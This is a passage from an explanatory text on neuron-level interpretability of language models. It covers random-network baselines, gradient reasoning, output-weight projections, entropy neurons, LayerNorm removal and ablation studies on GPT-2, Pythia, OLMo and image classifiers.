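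Some of this failure probably comes from how he made the list. A token needed only ten occurrences to qualify. In the layer he used, the median rise in loss was 0.003, but one occurrence in twenty had a rise above 0.45. A single occurrence with a rise a little over 0.5 could therefore put a token on the list, even if the other nine were near zero. Top-activating examples carry the same risk, because selecting the extremes of noisy data will produce some patterns that disappear in new data.

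### Patterns in networks that have learned nothing

A pattern can recur in every dataset without being a result of training. In a transformer, each occurrence of a token starts from the same vector, called its embedding. If we ignore attention, position and normalisation, the input to a neuron in the first MLP at token $t$ is the embedding $e_t$. The weighted sum $w_{\text{in}} \cdot e_t$ is then fixed for each token, so ranking the vocabulary by this sum gives the same order in every text. This is true for any input weights, including random ones.

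Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and their sums follow a normal distribution. About 12 tokens will have sums more than 3.5 standard deviations above the average. If the neuron's constant $b$ set its threshold at that level, the neuron would fire only on those 12 tokens, every time they occurred. With a lower threshold it would fire on many more tokens, but the same 12 would still fill its top-activating examples.

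These tokens may also look related. If the entries of $w_{\text{in}}$ are independent random numbers with mean zero and equal variance, then for any two tokens $a$ and $b$,

$$\text{corr}(w_{\text{in}} \cdot e_a,\; w_{\text{in}} \cdot e_b) = \frac{e_a \cdot e_b}{\lVert e_a \rVert \, \lVert e_b \rVert},$$

which is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. Suppose this is 0.8 for 1986 and 1987. If a random neuron happens to give 1987 a sum 3.5 standard deviations above average, we should expect 2.8 for 1986, because 0.8 × 3.5 = 2.8. So if the embeddings of years lie close together, a few out of many thousands of random neurons may well look like year neurons. In deeper layers the stream also contains information from the context, which blurs the effect, but each occurrence of a token still starts from the same place.

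Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the illusion they described for single neurons in BERT also appeared for linear combinations of activations, which are directions that mix many neurons. Although BERT had been trained, it may not use a combination that a researcher picks.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) also removed the transformer's training. They trained SAEs on the residual streams of several versions of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. One version was the trained model and another was a copy saved before training began. In two more, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread, and either kept the trained embeddings or randomised those too. As a control, they used the trained model but gave every occurrence of a token a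 new random embedding. A language model described 100 features from each SAE, and a fuzzing test scored the descriptions.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The randomised versions did relatively worse in small models, such as the one with 70 million parameters. The control's layers were fully trained, but its features became almost impossible to describe once tokens no longer had fixed embeddings. This fits the idea that fixed embeddings are enough to produce patterns, although random embeddings also disrupt everything else a trained model does.

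For example, one feature from the copy of the model saved before training fires on the word "papers". Its top examples include abrasive papers and the papers needed for a vehicle. Its automatic description mentions academic papers, court documents and research, which makes the feature sound much more sophisticated than it is.

The trained and randomised models did differ in how many distinct tokens activated a feature, which Heap and colleagues measured with entropy. If $p_t$ is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token $t$ in its top examples, the entropy in bits is $-\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$. It is 0 for a feature that fires only on "papers", and 3 for one that divides its activation equally among eight tokens. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer. In the randomised ones it tended to be lower, and the features didn't become more complex in deeper layers.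 The trained model also had some features with both high entropy and high description scores, so a description could capture their activation even though they fired on many different tokens. This is better evidence of learning than a pattern that involves a single token.

These results are about SAE features and may not carry over to neurons. Heap and colleagues kept the transformers random but trained the SAEs, which search for directions that are only occasionally active. An SAE could find a "papers" direction that is spread over many neurons, none of which shows the pattern. They note that single neurons in a random network may well respond to several unrelated concepts. They also conclude that average description scores don't reveal the difference between features from trained models and features from random ones, but they don't claim that the trained models' features are no better.

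### The argument from training

The best argument for inferring from a pattern that a neuron has a role is that training shaped the neuron's input weights, and could do so only through their effect on the model's predictions.

To see why, write the neuron's activation at position $t$ as $n_t = g(a_t)$, where $a_t = w_{\text{in}} \cdot x_t + b$, and let $L$ be the training loss. By the chain rule,

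$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{\text{in}}} = \sum_t \delta_t \, g'(a_t)\, x_t, \qquad \text{where } \delta_t = \frac{\partial L}{\partial n_t} .$$

Here $\delta_t$ is the rate at which the loss changes with the activation, so it depends on the output weights and all the later layers, as does the effect on the logits derived earlier. If the neuron had no downstream effect, $\delta_t$ would be zero everywhere and training would not change the input weights, except through weight decay.

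Gradient descent repeatedly subtracts a small multiple $\alpha$ of this gradient. The input weights at the end of training are therefore

$$w_{\text{in}}^{\text{end}} = w_{\text{in}}^{\text{start}} - \alpha \sum_{\text{steps}} \sum_t \delta_t \, g'(a_t)\, x_t .$$

Training changes the neuron's weights by adding a sum of inputs, each scaled by how much the neuron's activation affected the loss on that input. For example, suppose a year has input (1, 0), an ordinary word has input (0, 1), and the weights start at (0.1, 0.1). Suppose also that a higher activation would reduce the loss on years, with $\delta = -0.5$, but make no difference on ordinary words, and let $g' = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.1$. After one step on a year and a word, the weights are (0.15, 0.1). The neuron now responds more strongly to years because a higher activation on them reduces the loss, while its response to ordinary words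 is unchanged.

If training created a pattern, there is good reason to think the neuron had an effect at some point. This doesn't establish that the effect still exists, or that it concerns the token that follows a year. The final weights are their starting values plus the sum of updates from many steps, positions and inputs, and we can't recover the individual updates from the total.

The pattern may come from the neuron's random initial input weights, which already favour some tokens over others. We can check this in models such as Pythia, whose weights from before training are public, by testing whether the untrained neuron already activated more strongly on years than on most other tokens.

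The year neuron may also have affected predictions only early in training, for example if later layers then began using a better source of the same information and stopped using the neuron's output. From then on $\delta_t$ would be zero and gradient updates would stop changing the input weights, which would still point at years. Many training methods also shrink all weights slightly at each step, but this would take a long time to erase the input weights. With a constant learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, about 74% of a weight's value remains after 10,000 steps. Shrinking the weight vector also doesn't change which tokens it ranks highest.

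Nor does the loss in the formula distinguish the next token from later ones. If $L_s$ is the loss on the prediction made at position $s$, then

$$\delta_t = \sum_{s \ge t} \frac{\partial L_s}{\partial n_t} .$$

Only the term with $s = t$ concerns the token immediately after the year. The other terms can shape the input weights without that term, as they did in Wu and colleagues' artificial task, where the model learned to compute a value at positions where it was never part of the correct output.

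Inputs other than years may have shaped the neuron's weights. Suppose training pushed the neuron to fire equally on prices, with input (1, 0), and on names of months, with input (0, 1), and so added (1, 1) to its weights. Suppose also that years have something in common with both, and that their input is (0.71, 0.71), which also has length 1. The added weights contribute 1 to the neuron's sum on prices, 1 on months and 1.42 on years. Years would then fill the top examples, even though the neuron's activation on years had never affected the loss.

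Gradient descent can also produce a pattern by reducing a neuron's activation wherever that activation increases the loss. A neuron that began by firing on all kinds of numbers might end up firing only on years because years were the only case where its activation did not increase the loss.

A strong, clean activation pattern isn't evidence that a neuron has a large effect on predictions either. Adam, a widely used training algorithm, divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. If all of a neuron's gradients were a thousand times smaller, Adam would still change its weights by almost the same amount at each step. So a tiny but consistent benefit to prediction can shape a neuron's input weights about as quickly as a large one.

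Leftovers and accidents probably don't account for most of the conspicuous patterns in a well-trained model, so such a pattern is a good reason to test a neuron. The obvious quantity to measure is $\delta_t$ on years in the finished model, which the activation record doesn't contain. But the average of $\delta_t$ can be close to zero even for a neuron whose removal would do serious damage, because training tends to stop improving a neuron once small increases in its activation help about as often as they hurt.

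### What a stable pattern establishes

Some activation patterns pass much stricter tests than an inspection of the neuron's top examples. Voita and colleagues recorded the activations of neurons in OPT models on more than 5 million tokens of encyclopaedia text, mathematics, online discussion and code. They called a neuron a token detector if at least 95% of its activations fell on a small group of tokens and it was active at least 95% of the time when any of those tokens occurred. The 66-billion-parameter model had 5,351 such neurons, most of which detected variants of one word, such as its capitalised and plural forms.

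They also found neurons whose activation depends on a token's position in the text and hardly at all on which token it is. Some were active at every position in certain ranges and inactive elsewhere, and the ranges were the same in Wikipedia, mathematics and code. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten such neurons together covered all possible positions.

With evidence like this, we can say what activates a neuron, at least on the kinds of text tested, and predict its activations on more such text. A token detector also encodes its tokens in the sense defined earlier, because someone who saw only its activation could usually tell whether one of them was present. But the pattern's stability doesn't show that it was learned, because a random direction applied to fixed embeddings might also respond to one word wherever it occurs.

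A stable pattern also narrows where to look for a role. OPT models use a function $g$ that turns every negative sum into exactly zero, so a neuron that doesn't fire adds nothing to the residual stream. If the year neuron were in such a model and fired only on years, it could add to the residual stream only at years, though what it added could affect the next token or a later one.

Activation records can more easily rule out a neuron's contribution to a prediction than establish it. In some layers of the largest OPT model, more than 70% of the neurons never activated in over 20 million tokens of text. Removing them would not have changed the model's predictions on that text, though they may still respond to something too rare to have appeared in it.

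Zero activation is harder to interpret in a neuron that is active on most tokens but not on tokens that are years. Setting its activation to zero on a year would change nothing, because it is already zero. Later layers might still depend on the absence of its usual output, which we could test by setting its activation on the year to its average value on other tokens.

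## What a neuron's output weights show

A record of activations shows when a neuron is active, but not what it adds to the residual stream. That depends on its output weights, which anyone with a copy of the model can examine without running any text through it. Comparing these weights with the unembedding gives a list of the tokens that the neuron makes more or less likely, provided that nothing in between interferes. For some neurons, this list and a test on the running model are nearly enough to establish what the neuron does. For others, the list is misleading, because a neuron that seems to do nothing may change the model's confidence, and later layers may remove what a neuron adds.

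### From weights to tokens

To find out which tokens a neuron promotes, we take the dot product of its output weights with each token's row of the unembedding, as in the earlier calculation of direct effects. This gives the vector $W_U w_{\text{out}}$, which in GPT-2 has 50,257 entries, one for each token in the vocabulary. When the neuron's activation is positive, it promotes tokens with large positive entries and suppresses tokens with large negative entries.

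Each of these entries is the neuron's direct effect on a token's logit per unit of activation, before the final normalisation rescales it. If the year neuron had an entry of 0.3 for the closing bracket and 0.01 for a typical token, an activation of 6 would raise the bracket's logit by 1.8 and the typical token's by 0.06, before rescaling.

Reading 50,257 numbers for every neuron in a model is impractical, so Gurnee and colleagues summarise the shape of each neuron's list with three statistics. Variance measures how spread out the entries are. Skew is positive if the extreme entries are mostly high and negative if they are mostly low. Kurtosis measures how much of the spread comes from a few extreme entries, and is 3 for a normal distribution. Suppose a neuron's effects on 50,000 tokens follow a normal distribution, except that its effects on the 350 tokens for recent years are all ten standard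 deviations above the average of the rest. The kurtosis is then about 25 and the skew about 3. If those 350 effects were instead ten standard deviations below the average, the kurtosis would be the same and the skew would be about −3.

With these statistics, Gurnee and colleagues distinguish three types of neuron by their output:

- Prediction neurons have high kurtosis and positive skew. One of them raises the logits of whole numbers between 1700 and 2050.
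- Suppression neurons have high kurtosis and negative skew. One lowers the logits of tokens that contain an opening bracket.
- Partition neurons have high variance, because they shift most of the vocabulary. One promotes tokens that begin with a space and suppresses those that don't.

In five separately trained copies of GPT2-medium, prediction neurons became more common from about halfway through the layers until close to the end, where suppression neurons suddenly outnumbered them. The pattern was much the same in Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

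The same paper has some evidence that activation patterns are informative. Gurnee and colleagues used 100 million tokens of text to look for neurons that fire on the same inputs in all five copies of the model, each trained from a different random start. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in one copy (about one in eighty) passed their threshold, but almost all of those in later layers were prediction, suppression or partition neurons. So a pattern that recurs across training runs does tend to go with a recognisable effect on the vocabulary, at least in later layers.

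### The "an" neuron

The best-known case in which activations, output weights and an intervention all agree comes from a 2023 study of how GPT-2 predicts "a" or "an" before it has produced the next word. The researchers had trouble finding a prompt that made "an" much more likely than "a". The one they used, with GPT-2 Large, describes someone picking a pear from a pear tree and then climbing an apple tree, and it ends after the second "picked". The model then gives "an" a probability of 64%. If "lemon" replaces "apple", "a" becomes more likely than "an".

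They then used activation patching, running the model on the lemon prompt while replacing one activation with its value from the apple prompt. If the model moves towards "an", that activation matters to the choice. The MLPs in the first layer and layer 31 (counting from 0) stood out. The first layer's MLP seems to matter for almost everything GPT-2 does. Patching the whole MLP in layer 31 recovered 49% of the apple prompt's difference between the logits of "an" and "a", and patching only neuron 892 in that layer recovered 50%.

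This experiment recomputes everything after the neuron, so it measures the neuron's total effect on the difference between the two logits, but not how the neuron produced that effect. The neuron might have suppressed "a", or written something that a later neuron used to raise the logit for "an". The output weights support a simpler explanation, which is that the neuron more or less adds the direction for "an" to the residual stream. Their product with the unembedding row for "an" is far larger than for ordinary tokens, and the few other outliers include "An" and "an" without its leading space.

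The neuron's activations are consistent with its output weights. In each of the 20 passages from a large dataset where it is most active, "an" comes next. Over about 10 million tokens of varied text, the model's top prediction was "an" more often when the neuron was more active, and always "an" at the highest activations.

The neuron has a functional role on the apple prompt, since changing its activation there shifts the prediction towards a specific word. It isn't the whole explanation even there, because half of the logit difference did not come back. The rest of layer 31 doesn't account for the missing half, since patching the whole layer did no better than patching the one neuron. Other layers must contribute, or the remainder depends on several activations changing together. Attention in layer 26 appears to bring in the information about the apple, for instance. Other neurons also have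 output weights that point towards "an", and the model may rely on them in other sentences. (The six neurons that act after "an" has appeared in the text are a separate case, which comes up later with other groups.)

The patching result also covers only one pair of prompts. The evidence that the neuron has the same effect on other prompts is that its activation correlates with the model's predictions, and a common cause could explain part of that correlation. The output weights make it less likely that a common cause explains all of it, because a neuron that fires strongly and writes the direction for "an" in a late layer has a clear way to make the model more likely to predict "an".

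A neuron's best-matching token can be misleading because the neuron may promote other tokens too. In a search for neurons like the "an" neuron, neuron 1921 in layer 28 stood out because its output weights matched "though" much better than any other neuron's did. But its activation was linked to predictions of "though" much less cleanly than the "an" neuron's was to predictions of "an". The neuron also promotes "however", so many of its strong activations came before "however" and counted as failures to predict "though". A stricter search required the neuron and the token to be each other's best match by a clear margin. In the five best pairs, activation correlated strongly with prediction, but this doesn't establish that the match between weights and token measures influence in general.

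### When the input and output differ

The "an" neuron fires when the next token is "an", and it promotes "an". Someone who saw only its activations would guess this effect correctly, but the same guess about a suppression neuron would get the sign wrong. Gurnee and colleagues noticed that neurons that suppress years are active far more often when the next token is a year, such as 1970, so their top-activating examples would look just like those of a neuron that promotes years.

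Suppressing a token that is often correct can improve a model's predictions. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these neurons fire when a year is plausible but not certain, and that several prediction and suppression neurons together give a better-calibrated estimate than one could alone. Suppose the model gives a year a probability of 90% in contexts where a year follows only 70% of the time. If everything else counts as a single alternative, the model's average loss is 0.76. A neuron that lowers the year's logit by 1.35 reduces the probability to 70% and the average loss to 0.61. The loss rises in the 70% of cases where a year follows, but falls enough in the other 30% to lower the average.

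To find out how often neurons write something close to what they detect, Gerstner and Schütze compared input and output weights in 12 models with gated MLPs, from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. Each neuron in these MLPs has two vectors of input weights, called the gate and the linear input. The model computes a weighted sum with each vector, passes only the gate's sum through a non-linear function, and multiplies the two results. Gerstner and Schütze took the cosine of the angle between the output weights and each input vector, and counted a cosine as clearly different from zero if it was beyond ±0.5. They used these cosines to sort neurons into six classes. The sign of the cosine with the gate doesn't matter, because flipping the signs of both the linear input and the output weights leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged.

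| Class | Output weights align with | Usual effect | Example from OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Gate and linear input | Strengthens a direction already present | Promotes "review" when it is already a likely continuation |
| Conditional enrichment | Linear input | The same, if a separate gate condition holds | Promotes "well" after "Oh" |
| Depletion | Gate, and the opposite of the linear input | Weakens a direction already present | Weakens "again" where "meanwhile" or "instead" follows |
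| Conditional depletion | The opposite of the linear input | The same, if a separate gate condition holds | Promotes "these" where it is absent but "these days" would fit |
| Proportional change | Gate | Adds or subtracts the gate's direction, by an amount that the linear input sets | Promotes "when" if time-related words are likely |
| Orthogonal output | Neither | Writes a direction that it does not detect | Promotes "there" after "here or" |

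In Llama-3.2-3B, which the paper describes as representative, about 75% of neurons had orthogonal output. More than 80% of the rest were conditional enrichment neurons. These were concentrated in early-middle layers, and in layers 7 to 11 the share of neurons that write close to a direction they detect reached 50%. The last few layers had fewer such neurons, and they were more often proportional change or depletion neurons. All 12 models broadly shifted from enrichment to depletion across their layers, though some also had many conditional depletion neurons in middle and late layers.

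This kind of alignment is better evidence of training than a clear activation pattern. In a space with 3,000 dimensions, the cosine between two random vectors has a standard deviation of about 0.018, so a cosine of 0.5 almost never occurs by chance. But a learned relationship between a neuron's input and output doesn't show that later layers use the output. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that enrichment neurons help the model build up information about a concept and that depletion neurons remove information the prediction doesn't need, but they leave the ablations that would test this to future work.

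A neuron's input and output can be related even when the cosine between them is near zero. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, but each has a cosine of 0.71 with (1, 1). If (1, 1) were the direction for "review", a neuron could detect "review" with one vector and promote it with the other. In many of the neurons, the gate and the linear input are likewise nearly at right angles yet seem to detect the same concept. So the 75% figure probably overestimates how many neurons have outputs unrelated to what activates them. Gerstner and Schütze chose their six examples because they were easy to interpret, and all six are in the model's last few layers.

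A neuron that fires on years could have quite different effects depending on which of these classes it belongs to. An enrichment neuron would strengthen the representation of the year, perhaps for a later layer to use. A depletion neuron would weaken it, and a neuron with orthogonal output might promote a closing bracket.

### Splitting a neuron's weights

The projection is harder to read when a neuron promotes several unrelated groups of tokens at once. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, introduced a method called ROTATE that tries to separate the groups without using any text. It begins with a vector of weights $w$, from either the input or the output side, and searches for a nearby vector $v$ whose projection onto the vocabulary has higher kurtosis. It does this by minimising

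$$-\lambda \log\big(1 + \text{Kurt}(W_U v)\big) + 1 - \cos(w, v).$$

The logarithm rewards vectors that act strongly on a few tokens. The cosine keeps $v$ close to the original weights, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. ROTATE then masks the tokens that contributed most to the kurtosis, so that it doesn't find the same vector twice, and searches again. In the main experiments it ran 50 times on each weight vector. Avrahamy and colleagues call the resulting vectors vocabulary channels.

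Two findings support using kurtosis as a guide. First, earlier work had identified neurons in Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B that strongly promote a single concept, and the median kurtosis of those neurons was at the 90th and 95th percentiles of randomly chosen neurons from the same layers. Second, kurtosis rose sharply early in the training of another OLMo model, so high kurtosis isn't just an artefact of the architecture.

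To test the input side, Avrahamy and colleagues took 100 random neurons from each of two layers in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-it. A language model described each channel, then wrote texts that matched the description and neutral texts. A channel passed if the matching texts activated the neuron significantly more than the neutral ones. Between 46% and 71% of channels passed, depending on the layer, compared with 33% to 49% for descriptions based on sparse autoencoder features. The random baseline passed 17% to 25% of the time, which suggests the test is easier to pass than its 5% significance threshold implies.

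In another test, a language model was given a text that strongly activated a neuron and had to pick the relevant channel's description from five options, four of which came from other neurons. It was right 49% to 60% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Both tests measure what activates the neuron. They show that input weights can reveal patterns that a reading of top examples might miss, but they don't measure the neuron's effect on the prediction.

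The output-side test comes closer. Avrahamy and colleagues removed one channel from a neuron's output weights, then gave the model a prompt in which several items each appear twice in a row. They replaced the last item with the weight vector so that the model would try to express it in words. Removing the channel made its top 50 tokens appear 87% to 90% less often in the model's answers. When they removed a different channel from the same neuron, those tokens appeared 14% to 24% more often on average, with wide variation.

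So the channels are at least partly separable, and the model can express them as words. But the result partly follows from how the 50 tokens were chosen, since they are by definition the ones the removed channel promotes most. The prompt also forces the model to put the vector into words, which ordinary text doesn't. A channel for closing brackets could pass this test even if the neuron never fired strongly enough on real text to affect a bracket. To establish a role in prediction, we would have to remove the channel while the model reads years in ordinary sentences and see whether closing brackets become less likely.

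### Neurons that look inert

A projection onto the vocabulary shows only a neuron's direct effect through the unembedding. A neuron may instead affect an attention layer, whose heads copy information between positions. Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that can effectively turn off a head. Each head divides a fixed total of attention among the earlier tokens, and heads often place nearly all of it on the marker at the start of the text. In GPT2-medium, the median head's output for that marker is 19.4 times smaller than its average output for other tokens, so a neuron that directs a head's attention to the marker nearly turns the head off.

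To find such neurons, they compared each neuron's output weights with the direction that makes a head attend to the marker. Neuron 3594 in layer 4 had the highest score for one head in layer 5. When they deleted the neuron's contribution from that head's input, the head paid less attention to the marker and its output grew. How this affects the next token depends on what the head would otherwise have copied. A list of tokens that the neuron promotes would not show this effect.

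A neuron in the last MLP layer may be useful even if it has little direct effect on any logit and there is no later attention for it to affect. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in the last layer of GPT2-medium that had the 15th-longest weights of any neuron in the model, yet its projection onto the vocabulary had the lowest variance of all. Training with weight decay keeps shrinking weights, so long ones suggest that the neuron is useful. This is only a hint, since most of the other neurons with very long weights mainly fired on the marker at the start of the text. When they fixed the neuron's activation at high values, the model became much less confident, while the rank of the correct next token hardly changed.

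Stolfo and colleagues worked out how these entropy neurons act. (Entropy measures how spread out the predicted probabilities are.) They analysed the unembedding with a singular value decomposition, which finds perpendicular directions in the residual stream and measures how strongly the matrix transmits each one. In GPT-2 Small the stream has 768 dimensions, and transmission drops almost to zero after about the 755th direction. They treated the last 12 directions as an effective null space, meaning a part of the stream that the unembedding barely reads. If the columns of $V_0$ are these directions, the fraction of a neuron's output weights that lies in the null space is

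$$\rho = \frac{\lVert V_0^\top w_{\text{out}} \rVert}{\lVert w_{\text{out}} \rVert} .$$

A random vector typically has a $\rho$ of about $\sqrt{12/768} = 0.125$. The entropy neurons write almost exclusively into the null space, so their $\rho$ is close to 1.

Their output still makes the stream longer, and the final normalisation divides by the stream's size, as in the earlier toy calculation. If the rest of the stream is $h$ and the neuron adds a perpendicular vector $u$ that the unembedding doesn't read, every logit shrinks by the factor $\lVert h\rVert / \sqrt{\lVert h\rVert^2 + \lVert u\rVert^2}$, apart from any constant terms. If $u$ is half as long as $h$, the factor is 0.89. The order of the tokens stays the same, but two tokens whose logits differed by 4 (odds of about 55 to 1) would then differ by 3.58 (about 36 to 1).

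To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in the model's loss over 25,600 tokens. They measured the total effect by letting the final normalisation respond to the change, and the direct effect by keeping its scale fixed. The two effects did not differ significantly in 100 randomly chosen neurons. In six entropy neurons, the total effect was much larger than the direct effect, which for some was only a small fraction of the total. They found entropy neurons in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B.

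The neurons also do this on ordinary inputs, without anyone forcing their activations up. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small 100-token passages of text, each followed by a repeat of the same passage. The model becomes very confident during the repeat because it can copy what came before, and the activations of several entropy neurons change markedly there. When neuron 2378 in the last layer had its activation capped at its average from the first pass, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70%. The neuron makes the model's predictions less confident, which raises the loss slightly when the model is right and lowers it much more when the model is confidently wrong. It therefore has a functional role on repeated text, and we would have missed that role if we had relied on its projection onto the vocabulary.

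The output weights of the token frequency neurons in the same paper are misleading in another way. These neurons raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. One such neuron in Pythia 410M moves the model's predictions closer to the overall frequencies of tokens in text, even though it promotes rare tokens and suppresses common ones. Stolfo and colleagues attribute this to the model's tendency to predict common tokens even more often than their frequency warrants, which the neuron corrects. The projection correctly shows which tokens gain and lose, but the meaning of the change depends on what the model would have predicted without the neuron.

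### Removing LayerNorm

If entropy neurons act by changing the scale of the final normalisation, they should stop working when that scale can't change. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) made it possible to test this in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, where they removed the normalisation from all four sizes of GPT-2. Each LayerNorm originally divided by the stream's current spread, and they made it divide by a fixed average instead. They changed one LayerNorm at a time and trained the model a little further after each change so that it could adjust. The resulting models predict text nearly as well as the originals. In GPT-2 Medium, the loss on a filtered collection of general text was 2.64, compared with 2.54 for the original. As a control, they gave another copy the same amount of extra training but left its LayerNorms in place.

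The same three neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Medium met the criteria for entropy neurons in the original model, the control and the model without LayerNorm. Baroni and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average, using 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, and measured the change in loss. The loss rose for all three neurons in the original model. The effect was much smaller in the control and disappeared in the model without LayerNorm.

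The control shows that part of the decline comes from the extra training, but the rest fits Stolfo and colleagues' explanation. The neurons still had long output weights with little effect on individual logits, but nothing downstream responded to them anymore. The model without LayerNorm was also more confident, with an average entropy of 2.53 compared with 2.86 in the original, and its predicted probabilities matched its accuracy less well. Baroni and colleagues doubt that the loss of these neurons' effect explains all of this, since more variable inputs may also have impaired other parts of the model.

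They also used the same models to measure how much the usual shortcut of holding the final scale fixed distorts estimates of direct effects. They compared it with removing a component's output from the final stream and recalculating the scale. For the attention heads of GPT-2 Small, the average error was 49% of the average effect size (95% interval 30% to 66%). Without LayerNorm, the two calculations are identical. These figures are for attention heads and the logit of the correct token, and Stolfo and colleagues found no such gap in the loss effects of the random neurons they tested. Still, holding the scale fixed can give a substantially wrong estimate of a direct contribution to a logit, even before we consider later layers.

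### Output that later layers remove

Later layers can remove what a neuron has written, so a neuron with a strong and specific projection onto the vocabulary may contribute little to the final prediction. The removal can also be partial. Suppose the year neuron adds 4 units in the direction that promotes a closing bracket, and this raises a later neuron's activation by 2. If the later neuron's output weight in that direction is −1.5, it subtracts 3 units and leaves 1. The projection of the year neuron's output weights does not account for this subtraction.

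Some neurons have weights suited to cancelling what earlier neurons write. The depletion neurons that Gerstner and Schütze found in the last few layers detect a direction and write roughly its opposite. The suppression neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found at the end of GPT-2 may have a similar effect. Gurnee and colleagues propose that the late layers first build up predictions and then sharpen or calibrate them, partly by suppressing tokens that earlier neurons promoted. A neuron in the middle of the model might therefore appear to promote tokens for years even though little of that effect remains in the final output.

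Weights alone don't show how much of a neuron's output later layers remove. A neuron can also do the opposite of what its class suggests, as the depletion neuron for "again" in OLMo-7B sometimes does. Its output weights point away from "again", so it makes "again" less likely when its activation is positive. But where "again" is a plausible continuation, as it can be after "once", the gate's weighted sum may be slightly below zero. The non-linear function in these models turns this into a small negative number rather than zero, so the activation is negative. The neuron then subtracts its output weights, which makes "again" slightly more likely.

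This problem also applies to the "an" neuron. Its output weights closely match "an", but GPT-2 Large has four more layers after layer 31, and any of them could have removed what the neuron wrote. The patching experiment let all four layers respond to the change in the neuron's activation, and patching still restored half of the logit difference between "an" and "a".

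## What intervening on selective neurons shows

A selective neuron responds much more to one class of input than to others, as the year neuron does to years. The "an" neuron in GPT-2 Large is selective and has a role in prediction, but we can't infer from it how often selective neurons have such a role, because researchers found it through its effect on the prediction and looked at its activations afterwards. A fairer test is to choose neurons for their activation patterns, change their activations, and see whether this affects the model's output more than the same change to other neurons. Researchers have run versions of this test on image classifiers and language models. The results are mixed and depend a good deal on how they measure selectivity and damage.

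### Changing an activation

Each of these interventions involves running the model twice on the same passage and changing the neuron's activation at a chosen position, such as "1987", in the second run. The methods use different replacement values, so they compare the original run with different alternatives. Suppose a neuron is active on most text, with an average activation of 4 and an activation of 6 at "1987".

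| Method | Replacement value | Change at "1987" | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | −6 | The neuron adds nothing |
| Mean ablation | 4, its average over a body of text | −2 | The neuron adds its usual amount |
| Resampled ablation | Its values on random other passages, such as 1, 3 and 8 | −5, −3 and +2 | The neuron responds to unrelated text |
| Activation patching | Its value on one chosen passage, such as 5.8 where "2003" replaces "1987" | −0.2 | The neuron responds to a different year |

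Zero ablation removes everything the neuron adds, including the 4 units it adds almost everywhere. Later layers may rely on those 4 units as a constant, so the damage may be unrelated to years. Mean ablation keeps the constant part and removes only what is specific to this position. If the neuron were inactive on everything except years, its average would be close to 0 and the two methods would give nearly the same result.

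The text used for the average also matters. An average over all text removes the information that the token is a year, while an average over years removes only the information about which year it is. The average may also be a value the neuron never takes. If its activation is 0 on half of all tokens and 8 on the other half, the average is 4, a value the later layers have never received from it. Resampled ablation uses only values that the neuron takes, but a single draw may be close to the original, so the method needs many runs.

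Ablation tests whether the prediction depends on the activation. Patching can also test whether the activation shifts the prediction towards the answer that the second passage makes likely. In the "an" experiment, the researchers put the apple prompt's activation into the lemon prompt, which tests whether this activation is enough to move the model towards "an". Patching in the other direction would test whether predicting "an" on the apple prompt depends on this activation, but it might have little effect if other neurons also promote "an".

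Finally, the result depends on which tokens we measure the loss over. Suppose silencing the year neuron raises the loss by 0.4 on year tokens and changes nothing elsewhere. If one token in 200 is a year, the average loss over all tokens rises by only 0.002, which is easy to dismiss.

### Selectivity and damage in image classifiers

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether selective units matter more than others in three image classifiers. One recognised handwritten digits, one sorted the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes, and one classified the larger photographs of ImageNet. A unit here is either a single neuron or a feature map, which applies the same weights at every location in the image. They measured a unit's selectivity as

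$$\frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}},$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is its average activation on the class that activates it most and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average on all the others. A unit that averages 6 on dogs and 2 on everything else scores 0.5, and a unit that responds only to dogs scores 1.

Morcos and colleagues then set each unit to zero and measured the rise in the network's loss on test images. In the digit network, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In the ImageNet network, removing selective feature maps did no more damage than removing unselective ones. The results were similar when they replaced selectivity with mutual information, which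 also picks out units that carry information about several classes. They concluded that explaining a network through its most selective units, or through the inputs that activate a unit most, may be misleading.

It should be relatively easy to infer a class-selective unit's role from its activation pattern, because the class that activates the unit is also one of the network's possible answers. The pattern of a neuron that fires on years is less directly related to the output, because being a year is a property of the current token and the model has to predict the next one. But Morcos and colleagues measured only the damage averaged over all classes, which could hide a large effect on one class.

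In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) measured accuracy on each class separately. One unit in a network that recognises 365 kinds of scene was selective for beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23% and on bedrooms by 15%. Removing a unit selective for waterfalls lowered accuracy on waterfall scenes by 50%. For more than half the units in the network's last convolutional layer, removing that unit alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10%. A unit's selectivity did not predict the drop in overall accuracy, as Morcos and colleagues had found, but it did predict the largest drop in any one class.

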